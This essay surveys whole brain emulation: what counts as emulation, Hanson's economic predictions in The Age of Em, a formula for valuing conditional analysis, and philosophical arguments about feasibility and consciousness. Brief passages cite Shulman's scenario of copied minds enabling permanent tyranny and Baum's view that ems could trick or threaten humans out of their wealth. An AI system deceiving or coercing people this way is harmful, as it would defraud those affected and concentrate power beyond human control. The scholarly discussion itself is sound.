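# Whole brain emulation: whether it is possible, and what analysis of an emulation transition is worth if it is not

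## What brain emulation is and what analyses of it predict

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying the workings of a human brain onto a computer. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. A good enough model would have that person's memories and skills, and would react to events much as that person would. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading".

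Much of the writing on brain emulation is about whether it is possible, but a few authors have studied what would follow if it were. The main one is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who has been working out since the 1990s how cheap emulations would change wages, cities and politics. His conclusions are detailed and often startling. Their value depends on whether emulation is possible and whether another technology changes the world first. The most obvious candidate is human-level AI, meaning software that can do nearly all the mental work people do but is not copied from a brain.

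### What counts as an emulation

The usual starting point is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. *Whole Brain Emulation* describes a software model of a particular brain, faithful enough that on suitable hardware it does essentially what the brain would have done. The term comes from computing, where a program that lets a laptop play games written for an old console is called an emulator. It reproduces what the console's processor and memory did with each bit, without modelling the voltages in the chips.

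A simulation mimics a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them. Sandberg and Bostrom define both terms formally in a footnote. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for inputs I, and produces outputs by another rule, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its state also changes by f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

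No model of a real brain can meet the strict version, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise and its behaviour to be something the original might have done. Most models in computational neuroscience fall well short of this, since they connect simplified neurons in simplified networks and don't represent any particular individual's brain.

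Emulation differs from AI in how much its builders need to understand. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to "porting" a program to a new machine, and AI to writing a new program from scratch. A programmer who knows the language can port code without knowing how it works. Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which they change, and that nobody has to know why the whole brain thinks. They accept that researchers would still need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test the result. Neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any one brain, falls between the two categories and is not emulation in this sense.

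### Scan, model, run

The work has three steps. For the scan, technicians separate the brain from other tissue, fix it chemically, perhaps dye it, and cut it into pieces small enough to image. They keep track of which cell on one cut face continues on the next. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain.

To turn the images into a model, software has to correct distortions, fill in lost data, trace each cell, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), and identify each cell's type. The model needs a map of the neurons and their connections, called a connectome, as well as numbers for how strongly and quickly each part responds and a mathematical account of how neurons of each type behave and learn.

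Running the model takes enough memory and processing power for the brain, plus a simulated or robotic body and something for that body to perceive. In the 1994 article, Hanson guessed that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad, but that crude eyes and fingers might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics.

Interviewed in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said brain emulation requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans, and models of every kind of brain cell. None of these is yet good enough. He expects people to see the transition coming if computers or scans are the last to be ready, but to be taken by surprise if the cell models are.

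Sandberg and Bostrom also grade what success would mean.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan of a brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, so that each component of the brain has an entry |
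| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or a waking state |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but no particular person's |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to hold a normal human job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original |
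| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Survival: the emulation is the original person, or a genuine continuation |

Levels 1a to 2 are milestones that come before emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set aside levels 6a, 6b and 6c as poorly understood and hard to test, and they say it is not obvious how far achieving levels 4 and 5 would also achieve these. Levels 5 and 6a matter most to an economist, because an employer wants a particular person's skills in a form that can do the job. Whether the emulation is conscious hardly matters for this purpose. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that some people would doubt that an emulation feels anything, but argued that it would have to act as if it did, so many others would believe that it does.

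### Where transition analysis came from

The Oxford workshop deliberately left out economics and ethics. Transition analysis covers these by assuming that emulation has arrived and working out what would follow for the economy, politics or safety. It studies the emulation transition, the period in which cheap emulations replace most human workers and reshape the economy.

Hanson told Horgan that he was the first person, and nearly the only one, to study those social consequences carefully. In his 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, he argued that computers as powerful as a brain might arrive long before anyone knows how to write a mind, because designing intelligence could be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If neuroscientists meanwhile learn to model small pieces of brain, people could move minds onto computers without understanding them. Because people would not understand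 these minds, they could not change them much. The new workers would have familiar motives but could be copied, a case that ordinary economics can handle. Hanson thought this made the scenario unusually clear compared with most visions of the future. He concluded that the population of "uploads" (his word at the time) would explode, wages would fall, and Darwinian selection would act on human values again. He advised governments to tax uploads, if they had to do something, rather than ban them.

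Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument to politics and catastrophic risk. His 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examines what happens when copies are willing to be deleted for the good of their group. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy on a short task, delete the copy and start again from the saved state. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold on jobs of under an hour. Emulations that valued their own survival would refuse. But if competition has already pushed pay down to the price of computing, even a modest productivity advantage lets the willing lineages outbid the rest for hardware.

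A ruler could use the same method to get reliable officials, staffing an army or a police force with copies of one thoroughly tested person and replacing each copy before its loyalties drifted. Shulman saw that this could make a permanent tyranny possible. It could also make treaties enforceable, since joint teams of copies from each side could inspect everybody. Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, which treats the paper as support for the institute's broader view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

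The fullest analysis of an emulation transition is Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap and then applies standard results from physics, computing and the social sciences, topic by topic. Where Hanson has to choose an assumption, he takes the most likely or the simplest, so markets are usually competitive and lightly regulated. The age of em begins when ems are cheap enough to displace humans from almost all jobs and ends when the economy turns into something else, which he does not claim to foresee. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he describes this picture as a "no-action baseline", which means working out what happens if nobody intervenes before asking what intervention could change.

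### Six of Hanson's predictions

The book ranges from cooling pipes to swear words. Six of its claims support most of the others.

1. **Copying a worker costs only the hardware to run the copy.** An em is a computer file. Load it onto blank hardware and the result is a second worker with the same memories and habits, whose experience diverges from that moment. The copy needs no childhood and no schooling, so a firm can train one em and copy it a million times. The number of workers can then grow as fast as factories turn out computers.

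2. **Wages fall towards the cost of running a worker.** As long as a job pays more than that, somebody gains by making another copy. Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer. She agrees to a copy if the copy could earn enough to pay back the loan for its own brain and body and still find life worth living. Most lawyers may refuse. A few who accept are enough, provided that they cannot conspire to keep pay up, and the wage drops to the lowest figure that any of them will take. In the book he puts numbers on the result: once about 1,000 people have gone through the scanner and about 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds exist, almost all wages lie within roughly a factor of four of the rent on em hardware and utilities. Ems at that wage are poor, though they need not go hungry or fall ill. Biological humans could not live on it. Hanson expects most of them to retire and live comfortably on their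 investments.

3. **The economy doubles in about a month.** In a common textbook model, output is a product of powers of capital and labour. If the exponent on capital is one third, doubling the machines while the workforce stays fixed raises output by only about 26 per cent, and today the workforce grows slowly. Hanson's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) makes the point that ems remove this brake, because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines. Double both and output doubles. The limit is then how quickly factories can reproduce their own equipment, which Hanson puts at one to three months with present methods, in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. History gives him a second estimate. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 under farming and every 15 under industry; another jump of similar proportions would bring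 the doubling time to somewhere between three and twelve weeks. He has also written of a week or less, but in an interview, Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, his best guess was a month. Fast minds are not the main cause. Slate Star Codex lists them among the reasons for the boom, while Hanson files that idea under growth myths.

4. **Minds run at different speeds**, since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times faster or slower than a human. An em at 1,000 times human speed costs about 1,000 times as much per hour and gets through 1,000 hours of thought, so each hour of thought costs the same and employers can choose the speed that suits the job. Managers and programmers run fast. Hanson takes 1,000 as typical because of how careers work: skills go out of date about as quickly as the economy doubles, and an em wants to finish a working life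 before that happens. A month at that speed feels like some 83 years.

5. **Most workers are copies of a few hundred people.** An employer who can copy the best candidate without limit has little reason to take the next best. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. His figures for the number of clans that matter vary: the book gives most wages to the top 1,000, he told Horgan "a few hundred humans", and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports a few hundred and perhaps as many as a thousand. In 1994 he thought that the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, for a different reason. If scanning is expensive and copying cheap, early uploads gain experience and a reputation that latecomers cannot match.

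6. **Motives and habits stay human**, because nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it. Ems inherit what Hanson called, in the Horgan interview, the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Engineers can make small adjustments, much as drugs do now, but the complexity of the design protects the large human capacities. Hanson thinks it likelier that some inclinations weaken, such as those for art, sex or parenting. "Human" here does not mean average. Competition picks out people who are unusually able and willing to work, so he expects a typical em to put in perhaps twelve hours of each day it experiences and to have a subjective age of 50 or more.

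## How the value of the analysis depends on its assumptions

Each of these predictions is conditional on someone emulating a brain, so a reader can accept all of them while believing that nobody ever will. The reasoning and the assumption therefore need separate evidence. A further question is how useful the reasoning would be if the assumption were false.

### Conditional claims and forecasts

The claim "if emulations are cheap, wages fall" depends only on the economics of copying workers, so every step of the argument would hold even if neuroscientists proved that brains cannot be emulated.

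Elementary logic is a bad way to reach the same result. Textbooks count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, so the impossibility of emulation would make Hanson's claim true, but it would also make "if emulations are cheap, wages triple" true. Hanson means that cheap emulations would cause wages to fall, and he can be wrong about this even if nobody ever gets to check. Similarly, when aircraft engineers calculate how far an airliner would glide with both engines dead, their answer is right or wrong whether or not the engines ever fail.

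If emulation is impossible, the analysis cannot support a forecast that wages will fall. That forecast requires both that cheap emulations would lower wages and that cheap emulations are coming. Without the second claim, wages may still fall for other reasons, or not at all. If the second claim is merely doubtful, the forecast can be no more probable than the claim. For example, if cheap emulations have a 10 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that they will lower wages is at most 10 per cent, even if the economics is perfect.

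The value of the analysis also depends on why emulation is impossible. If the obstacle is slow microscopes, we can easily imagine faster ones in an otherwise familiar world. If it is the laws of physics or the nature of the mind, we have to imagine different laws or different minds and work out what else would change. The wage argument still holds up fairly well, because it needs only a worker that can do the job and that an employer can copy. Hanson's prediction that motives and habits stay human is more vulnerable, because it assumes that the copy works internally as a brain does.

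Hanson himself keeps the two questions apart. When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, he replied that researchers should define many scenarios, apply theory to each, and set up betting markets to estimate which technologies are likely and when. In a Q&A for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he described his subject as the world "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI". In the book's *Introduction*, he calls it a guess that emulations will be the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale.

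Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, thought Hanson's reasoning was not rigorous. He wrote for Econlib (2016) that he could have suspended his disbelief about the technology if Hanson had reasoned rigorously from it.

### Four senses of "impossible"

People who call emulation impossible may mean any of four things. It might be impossible in principle, because of physics, the limits of computation or the nature of the mind. It might be possible in principle but not in practice, because people could never build good enough scanners, cell models or computers. It might be feasible but always too expensive to matter. Or it might become cheap too late to matter, because a rival technology had already transformed the economy.

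It is easy to confuse three questions: whether emulation is possible in principle, whether it is possible in practice, and whether it would change the labour market. Evidence about one often has little bearing on another. Suppose a government spent ten billion dollars and produced a single working emulation. This would prove wrong everyone who thought emulation impossible in principle or in practice, but it would not change the labour market.

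Hanson's analysis could apply to some jobs and not others, depending on what an emulation costs to run. If running one at human speed cost $300,000 a year, employers would copy surgeons and senior lawyers who earn more than that, and pay in those jobs would fall towards $300,000. A bus driver's wage would stay roughly the same. Hanson's full set of conclusions holds only if an emulation costs less than almost every job pays.

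Whether emulation arrives in time depends more on the progress of other kinds of AI than on the date. Hanson told Horgan that the technologies emulation needs will probably be good enough within roughly a century. An emulation in 2110 would be early enough if other AI had stalled well short of human level, but one in 2040 could be too late if other AI had already reached it.

### The three branches

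A simple formula shows how these uncertainties combine. Let p be the chance that emulation is possible, f the chance that it arrives first if it is possible, u the chance that the analysis is right in that case, and B the benefit of being prepared. Then:

value = p·f·u·B + p·(1−f)·t1·B + (1−p)·t2·B

The three terms cover the futures in which emulation comes first, comes late, or never comes. These futures have probabilities p·f, p·(1−f) and 1−p, which add up to one.

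Here "possible" means possible in principle, achievable in practice and affordable, because an emulation that nobody can afford changes nothing. So p is the product of three probabilities. Someone who gives emulation a 90 per cent chance of being possible in principle, a 50 per cent chance of being possible in practice if so, and then an 80 per cent chance of becoming cheap enough should set p at 36 per cent. Timing is part of f. If people could build an emulation cheaply but never do, because governments ban it or civilisation collapses first, that case belongs with the futures in which emulation never comes.

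B is the difference that a correct analysis would make if emulation did arrive first. It is large only if somebody can act on the warning. In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, Hanson gave a reason to expect that somebody can. He wrote that solutions that work in every context can be expensive, so learning about the context in which a problem will arise helps people aim their efforts. The same reasoning limits how far an analysis applies to other contexts, because a solution designed for one may work badly in another.

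The remaining symbols, t1 and t2, stand for transfer, the share of B that the analysis still delivers if emulation comes late (t1) or never (t2). For instance, an argument about any worker that can be copied might apply to AI software, but an argument about em retirement would probably be wasted. t1 and t2 have no u beside them because they already account for the risk of error.

In this example, B is 100, u is 0.3, t1 is 0.1 and t2 is 0.05. These figures are invented, so only the pattern matters.

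| Case | Emulation first | Emulation late | Emulation never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, f = 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Small f: p = 0.8, f = 0.05 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Small p: p = 0.05, f = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5.75 |

When emulation is likely and has an even chance of coming first, most of the value comes from the case Hanson wrote about. If f drops to 5 per cent, that case provides about an eighth of the total, and most of the value comes from the late-emulation term. If p drops to 5 per cent instead, most of the value comes from worlds with no emulations. With these numbers, the late term is larger than the first once f is below 25 per cent. If f stays at one half, the never term is larger than the other two combined once p is below 20 per cent.

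If nothing transfers, t1 and t2 are zero and the totals are 12, 1.2 and 0.75. So a sceptic about emulation and a sceptic about transfer can agree on p and f but still disagree widely about whether the work was worth doing.

The formula also helps in choosing what to study next. Raising u from 0.3 to 0.4, by getting more details of the em world right, adds 4 points in the top row of the table but only 0.4 in the second. Raising t1 from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 7.6 points in the second row. If emulation probably comes late, it is better to work on the conclusions that would also hold in a world with advanced AI, because another chapter on em cities would add very little.

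### How likely the analysis is to be right

The size of u depends heavily on what "right" means. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. No analysis of a whole society could be completely accurate, so u has to measure whether the analysis would be a useful guide.

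Besides assuming that brain emulation occurs, Hanson makes further assumptions, such as light regulation and ems that are hard to modify. He told Fitch that he also studies the settled em era and mostly sets aside the transition into it. He compared this kind of simplification to looking for the keys under the lamppost, which he says theorists usually do. According to Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Hanson considers the resulting scenario the most likely one if uploading occurs. It may still be improbable, because many other scenarios are possible.

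Baum also thinks it is too optimistic to expect humans who own part of the em economy to keep their wealth, since ems would be far more capable, have a profit motive, and could trick or threaten them out of it. If he is right, the prediction that matters most to living people fails while those about wages and growth hold, and a single value for u does not show this difference.

Caplan's estimate is much lower. In a follow-up for Econlib (2016), he argued that everything depends on which people employers choose to copy. He expects them to copy the most robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, and argued that in that case at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong. He placed Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy among tenured social scientists given the same task. Hanson considers slavery in the book and argues that low em wages would remove most of the profit from owning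 slaves. He also said that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were correct.

Hanson and Caplan tested this informally. Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* recounts that Hanson challenged Caplan to pick five pages at random, and a random number generator drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. On page 189 Hanson argues that the em economy would grow faster partly because it would replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively. At first that argument doesn't seem to depend much on whether anybody pays the ems, though Caplan could reply that a slave economy might be less competitive. Five pages are too few to fix a value for u, but sampling is a sensible way to estimate it.

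Past forecasts are another guide. In the book, Hanson cites a 1967 work by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that was 80 per cent correct on computers and communications and 50 per cent correct on other technology. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, objects that most such successes were simple numerical estimates looking 10 to 30 years ahead. The only one of Hanson's examples he finds comparable is a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins about life a century later. Alexander judged eight of its 28 predictions (29 per cent) even somewhat correct. But Watkins had to guess which technologies would appear as well as what they would do, so his record is closer to a test of p, f and u together than of u alone. It may therefore be too harsh a standard for a conditional analysis.

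### Hanson's own odds

Given his key assumptions, Hanson expected the book's analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations. Without assuming them, he expected at least 5 per cent. He quotes these figures on Overcoming Bias, but Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex quotes the same passage with 10 per cent as the second figure. The review came out in May 2016, just before the hardback's official release, and the preface to the revised 2018 paperback has 5 per cent. Hanson may have lowered the figure between editions, but a copying error would explain the mismatch equally well. Neither writer mentions a change.

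The ratio of the two figures roughly indicates how likely he thought his assumptions were. If the analysis is useful only when the assumptions hold, the overall chance that it is useful equals the chance that they hold times 30 per cent. An overall chance of 5 per cent then implies that the assumptions had about a 17 per cent chance of holding, or one in six. Alexander's figure of 10 per cent implies one in three.

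This reading can only be rough, because both numbers are lower bounds. The true values behind "at least 30" and "at least 5" could be 60 and 6, which would make the assumptions 10 per cent likely, or 30 and 15, which would make them 50 per cent likely. Strictly, it follows only that the assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of being true, and even this fails if some of the usefulness comes from futures in which the assumptions are false.

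The assumptions Hanson lists in the book include that emulation is possible, that there are limits on redesigning ems, and that other AI is less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. The one in six depends on both p and f. A p of 0.5 and an f of one third would give the same product as a p of 0.9 and an f of about 0.19, before allowing for the possibility that ems prove easy to redesign.

Hanson, in *Age of Em Paperback*, explains the 5 per cent as the chance that something like emulation is the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis is mostly right about what follows. This is p·f·u, with no credit for transfer. Other forecasters think emulation is less likely to come first. Barnett, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether ems would come before human-level AI written from scratch, and 71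 forecasters together gave this a 3 per cent chance. Since ems cannot come first without coming at all, that is an estimate of p·f. Multiplying it by Hanson's 30 per cent gives the case the book describes a chance of about 1 per cent.

Hanson has since raised his own figure sharply. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he gave an "unconditional" 80 per cent chance that the book will be a useful guide, mainly because he had come to think that ems could stay competitive at many jobs alongside advanced software. He offered to bet at even odds.

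The bet is narrower than "unconditional" suggests, because it starts only once ems are as cheap as the median human worker. Hanson claims that within D economic doublings after that point, there will be a period when ems earn more than X per cent of world income and the book is a useful guide. If ems never become that cheap, the bet never starts, so the estimate no longer includes p.

The role of f has changed as well. The 5 per cent in the paperback preface counts only futures in which emulation comes first. The bet also covers futures in which software already does much of the mental work and ems win some of it back, and Hanson thinks his scenario would still be relevant if ems collected only 10 per cent of world income. The 80 per cent is therefore close to an estimate of f·u + (1−f)·t1, the usefulness of the analysis once cheap ems exist. For someone who gives cheap ems an even chance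 of ever existing, the estimate falls to 40 per cent, plus whatever usefulness carries over to a world without them. Hanson also left D and X blank, and the bet is much easier to win with a longer period and a smaller share of income.

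## Can a brain be emulated in principle?

Before asking whether scanners and computers are good enough, we have to ask whether physics, the limits of computation or the nature of the mind rule emulation out. This is the first of the three probabilities that make up p. Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind their roadmap, and the case for possibility in principle rests mainly on four of them:

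1. The mind depends on the physical brain, so a copy of the brain's workings brings the mind's workings with it.
2. A computer can calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour.
3. Somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a scale below which a summary can stand in for the detail.
4. Researchers can model the parts without understanding the whole.

If all four hold, the argument for emulation is short. Hanson told Gizmodo that if the scan and cell models are good enough, the whole "must have the same input-output behavior as the original brain". Most serious objections concern what the scan and models would have to include to be good enough.

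In his 2013 paper *Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg found no convincing knock-down argument in the philosophy of mind against emulation. Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, quotes this remark in his *Journal of Philosophy* paper *Everything and More*. He agrees with it but sees reason for serious scepticism.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation able to hold a human job, their level 6a, needs no strong assumption about the nature of the mind. A conscious emulation, level 6b, needs the extra premise of multiple realisability, which is that the same mental state can occur in physically different things.

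### The mind's dependence on the brain

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts determine all other facts, including those about the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom call it a convenient but unnecessary assumption for brain emulation, because some non-physicalist theories would also let a mind appear in an emulation. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives the example of the biologist Michael Levin's framework, which isn't physicalist but fully supports the idea that minds can exist in materials other than brain tissue.

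The theories that would cause trouble for emulation are those in which the mind acts on neurons. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, describes one from the philosopher William Hasker, who compares consciousness to a magnetic field. Iron in the right arrangement produces a field, which then acts on the magnet. Hasker thinks that neurons in the right arrangement likewise produce a field of consciousness, which acts back on them. The philosopher John Searle, better known for arguing against the idea of thinking computers, also rejects this kind of theory. In 1992 he mocked the idea that neurons have "squirted out" a consciousness that then leads a life of its own.

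Even if Hasker is right, emulation may still be possible. Magnetic fields follow laws, and engineers routinely simulate them. If consciousness acted on neurons just as regularly, modellers could add its effects to the rules for each neuron. They would fail only if the mind followed no discoverable rule, and recordings should then show neurons firing without an adequate physical cause.

Other critics accept that the mind is physical but deny that it is confined to the brain. Some hold that moving a body is part of thinking, and others that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind. Mandelbaum treats this as a fairly easy problem. These views affect what surroundings an emulation needs, not what hardware it can run on, and anyone who could copy a whole brain could presumably supply a simulated body and some objects to handle. The body would have to include more than eyes and hands,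 though, because hormones from the adrenal glands and the sex organs also affect behaviour, as Mandelbaum points out.

### Whether a computer can calculate what a brain does

The second premise draws on the physical Church-Turing thesis. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, and the thesis is that it can compute any function that a physical system can compute. If this is true, a computer with enough time and memory could compute whatever a brain computes, though the thesis puts no limit on how much time that would take. Sandberg and Bostrom need only a slightly weaker claim. They say some brain activity could be uncomputable, as long as it has no relevant effect on behaviour.

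The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies even the weaker claim. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose says that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so she can't be following those rules. Since the same applies to any set of rules, he concludes that mathematical insight isn't computation. He expects the explanation to come from undiscovered physics that links quantum mechanics and gravity.

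The usual reply is that Gödel's statement is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent. A computer can also prove that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true. To do better than the computer, the mathematician would have to know that the rules her own brain follows are consistent. She has no list of those rules, and she makes mistakes. So Gödel's theorem doesn't show that thought is uncomputable, although physicists could still discover an uncomputable process that matters to neurons.

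Sandberg and Bostrom think that a full quantum-mechanical simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough to emulate it, even if theories of a "quantum mind" are correct. This answers theories that use known quantum mechanics, because a computer can in principle solve the equations to any desired accuracy, though doing so would take an enormous amount of computation. Penrose's theory is an exception because he proposes a process that no computer can calculate.

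They also mention that quantum theory may limit what a scan can measure, which is a separate problem from computing power. If a person's memories depended on the exact quantum state of her brain, nobody could read them out, so she could not be emulated, although emulating a generic human mind might still be possible.

One objection is that brains are partly analogue. A digital computer stores each quantity in steps, whereas the time between two nerve impulses can take any value. In theory, an analogue machine with infinitely precise quantities could compute things that no digital computer can. Sandberg and Bostrom reply, in what Shores calls the argument from noise, that no physical device has infinite precision. If a cell's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and noise blurs it by a tenth of a millivolt, only about 1,000 levels can make a difference, and ten binary digits can represent them.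 If that proves too coarse, adding a few more digits takes little extra memory.

Shores replies by citing research suggesting that analogue noise helps networks of neurons to learn, because being slightly wrong lets them explore new connections. He also cites evidence that the brain's noise is "wild", the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's term for randomness in which extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve and each event affects later ones unpredictably.

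But this shows only that an emulation needs the right kind of noise. Programmers can generate random numbers with frequent extreme values and long-lasting correlations, or take them from a physical source if a formula seems too regular. A digital emulation would fail only if the brain used differences smaller than its own noise, and Shores gives no evidence that it does.

### The scale at which detail stops mattering

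The third premise, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is harder to defend. In a laser, the behaviour of the light as a whole follows from equations that don't include individual atoms. Computer emulators rely on a similar separation between a program's logic and the voltages in the chips. But nobody can predict the large-scale motion of turbulent water without also simulating the small-scale motion.

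They don't know which case the brain resembles. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it has sensed, so small disturbances can grow. They say whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off at any scale. They suggest that a cut-off might lie at the synapse, between single molecules and their concentrations, or, at worst, at the level of atoms. A cut-off at the level of atoms would keep emulation possible in principle but make it extremely demanding.

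Tim Lee, a technology writer, thinks there is no reason to expect a usable cut-off between the details of a brain that an emulation must include and those it can ignore. His *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* responded to a podcast in which Hanson had described "porting" minds to computers. Lee argued that digital computers are easy to emulate because people designed them. A computer's specification lists the details that matter, so the programmer can ignore the rest, but nobody wrote a specification for the brain.

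In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson quotes Lee's objection and replies by appealing to what brains are for. He argues that a system whose job is to process signals has to keep them separate from everything else going on inside it, or a warm day or a heavy meal would scramble them. The physical quantities that carry the signals are therefore usually a tiny fraction of those in the system, and a copy needs to reproduce only that fraction. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, records that Hanson's evidence was the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which work without any detailed simulation of the ear as a physical system.

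He makes the same case with other organs. He told Horgan that scientists only partly understand muscle, bone, blood and skin, yet engineers have built working replacements for many of the body's systems. On this view, an em is another artificial organ, one that replaces the brain's signal processing.

Caplan (Econlib, 2012) called Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies". He has a point if "signal processor" covers anything that turns inputs into outputs, because then we can't infer from the label whether the inside is easy to copy. Hanson does make one claim that could be false, namely that the brain's signals are largely insulated from its other physical processes. There must be some insulation, since people can think in a range of temperatures and moods, but this doesn't show how much detail an emulation would need. The artificial ear is weak evidence on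 that question because it replaces a part at the edge of the nervous system, and a living brain learns to interpret its signals.

Mandelbaum's paper is largely about that remaining detail, and its main argument is that a connectome is not enough. Such a map leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. These neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off, or change its rhythm. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons and whose connectome has been mapped, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. Similarly, drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations in people within minutes, probably without altering any connections.

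This is a convincing case against copying only the wiring. Hanson points out that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most of what most jobs require. This suggests that a model could work with slightly wrong chemistry, but not that it could leave the chemistry out.

However, few advocates of emulation propose to leave out the brain's chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom rank eleven possible levels of detail, and their roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6. Level 4 includes how neurons fire and how synapses change as well as how they are wired, and level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Hanson told Horgan that the scans would need enough chemical as well as spatial resolution. Laboratory evidence about which level is required bears on the engineering, but in principle the chemistry is just more detail to measure and model.

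### Modelling the parts without understanding the whole

Mandelbaum thinks the extra detail does undermine the fourth premise. He says advocates of emulation can either accept that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, in which case a computer won't have it, or become what he calls subneural functionalists, who hold that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. He argues that the second option gives up the main attraction of emulation, which was that nobody would need to understand how the whole brain works.

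This conclusion seems too strong. Sandberg and Bostrom assume only that modellers understand the parts and how they interact. Smaller parts are more numerous, so modelling them takes more data and computing, but it doesn't require a theory of the whole. It may even require less understanding, since we understand the physics of molecules better than the functions of brain regions. Mandelbaum is right that the data and computing requirements could become prohibitive. He says emulation would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term if it needed a molecule-for-molecule copy.

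The neurologist Todd Feinberg, whose view Shores discusses, challenges the fourth premise more directly. When someone recognises her grandmother, some neurons respond to the whole visual field, others to lines, others to shapes, and a few perhaps only to the grandmother. Feinberg says that recognition needs all these layers working together, which counts against treating those few neurons as the top of a hierarchy. Shores infers that programmers might have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. He also quotes other writers who compare the brain to conversation at a cocktail party rather than to a chain of command.

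But a cocktail party is still made up of guests responding to what they hear, and someone who could model every guest accurately could simulate the conversation without a theory of parties. Sandberg and Bostrom give an example from the brain. If neurons firing in rhythm bind the features of an object together, and the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons, then a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone expected it. Feinberg's view would matter if the state of the whole brain affected a neuron by some route other than the signals and chemicals that reach it, but nothing in the grandmother example suggests that it does.

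The main difficulty with not understanding how the whole brain works is finding mistakes in an emulation. If an emulation fails to recognise its grandmother, somebody has to work out which of its billions of parts is wrong.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

Searle objects that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, just as running a computer model of a storm doesn't get anybody wet. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either.

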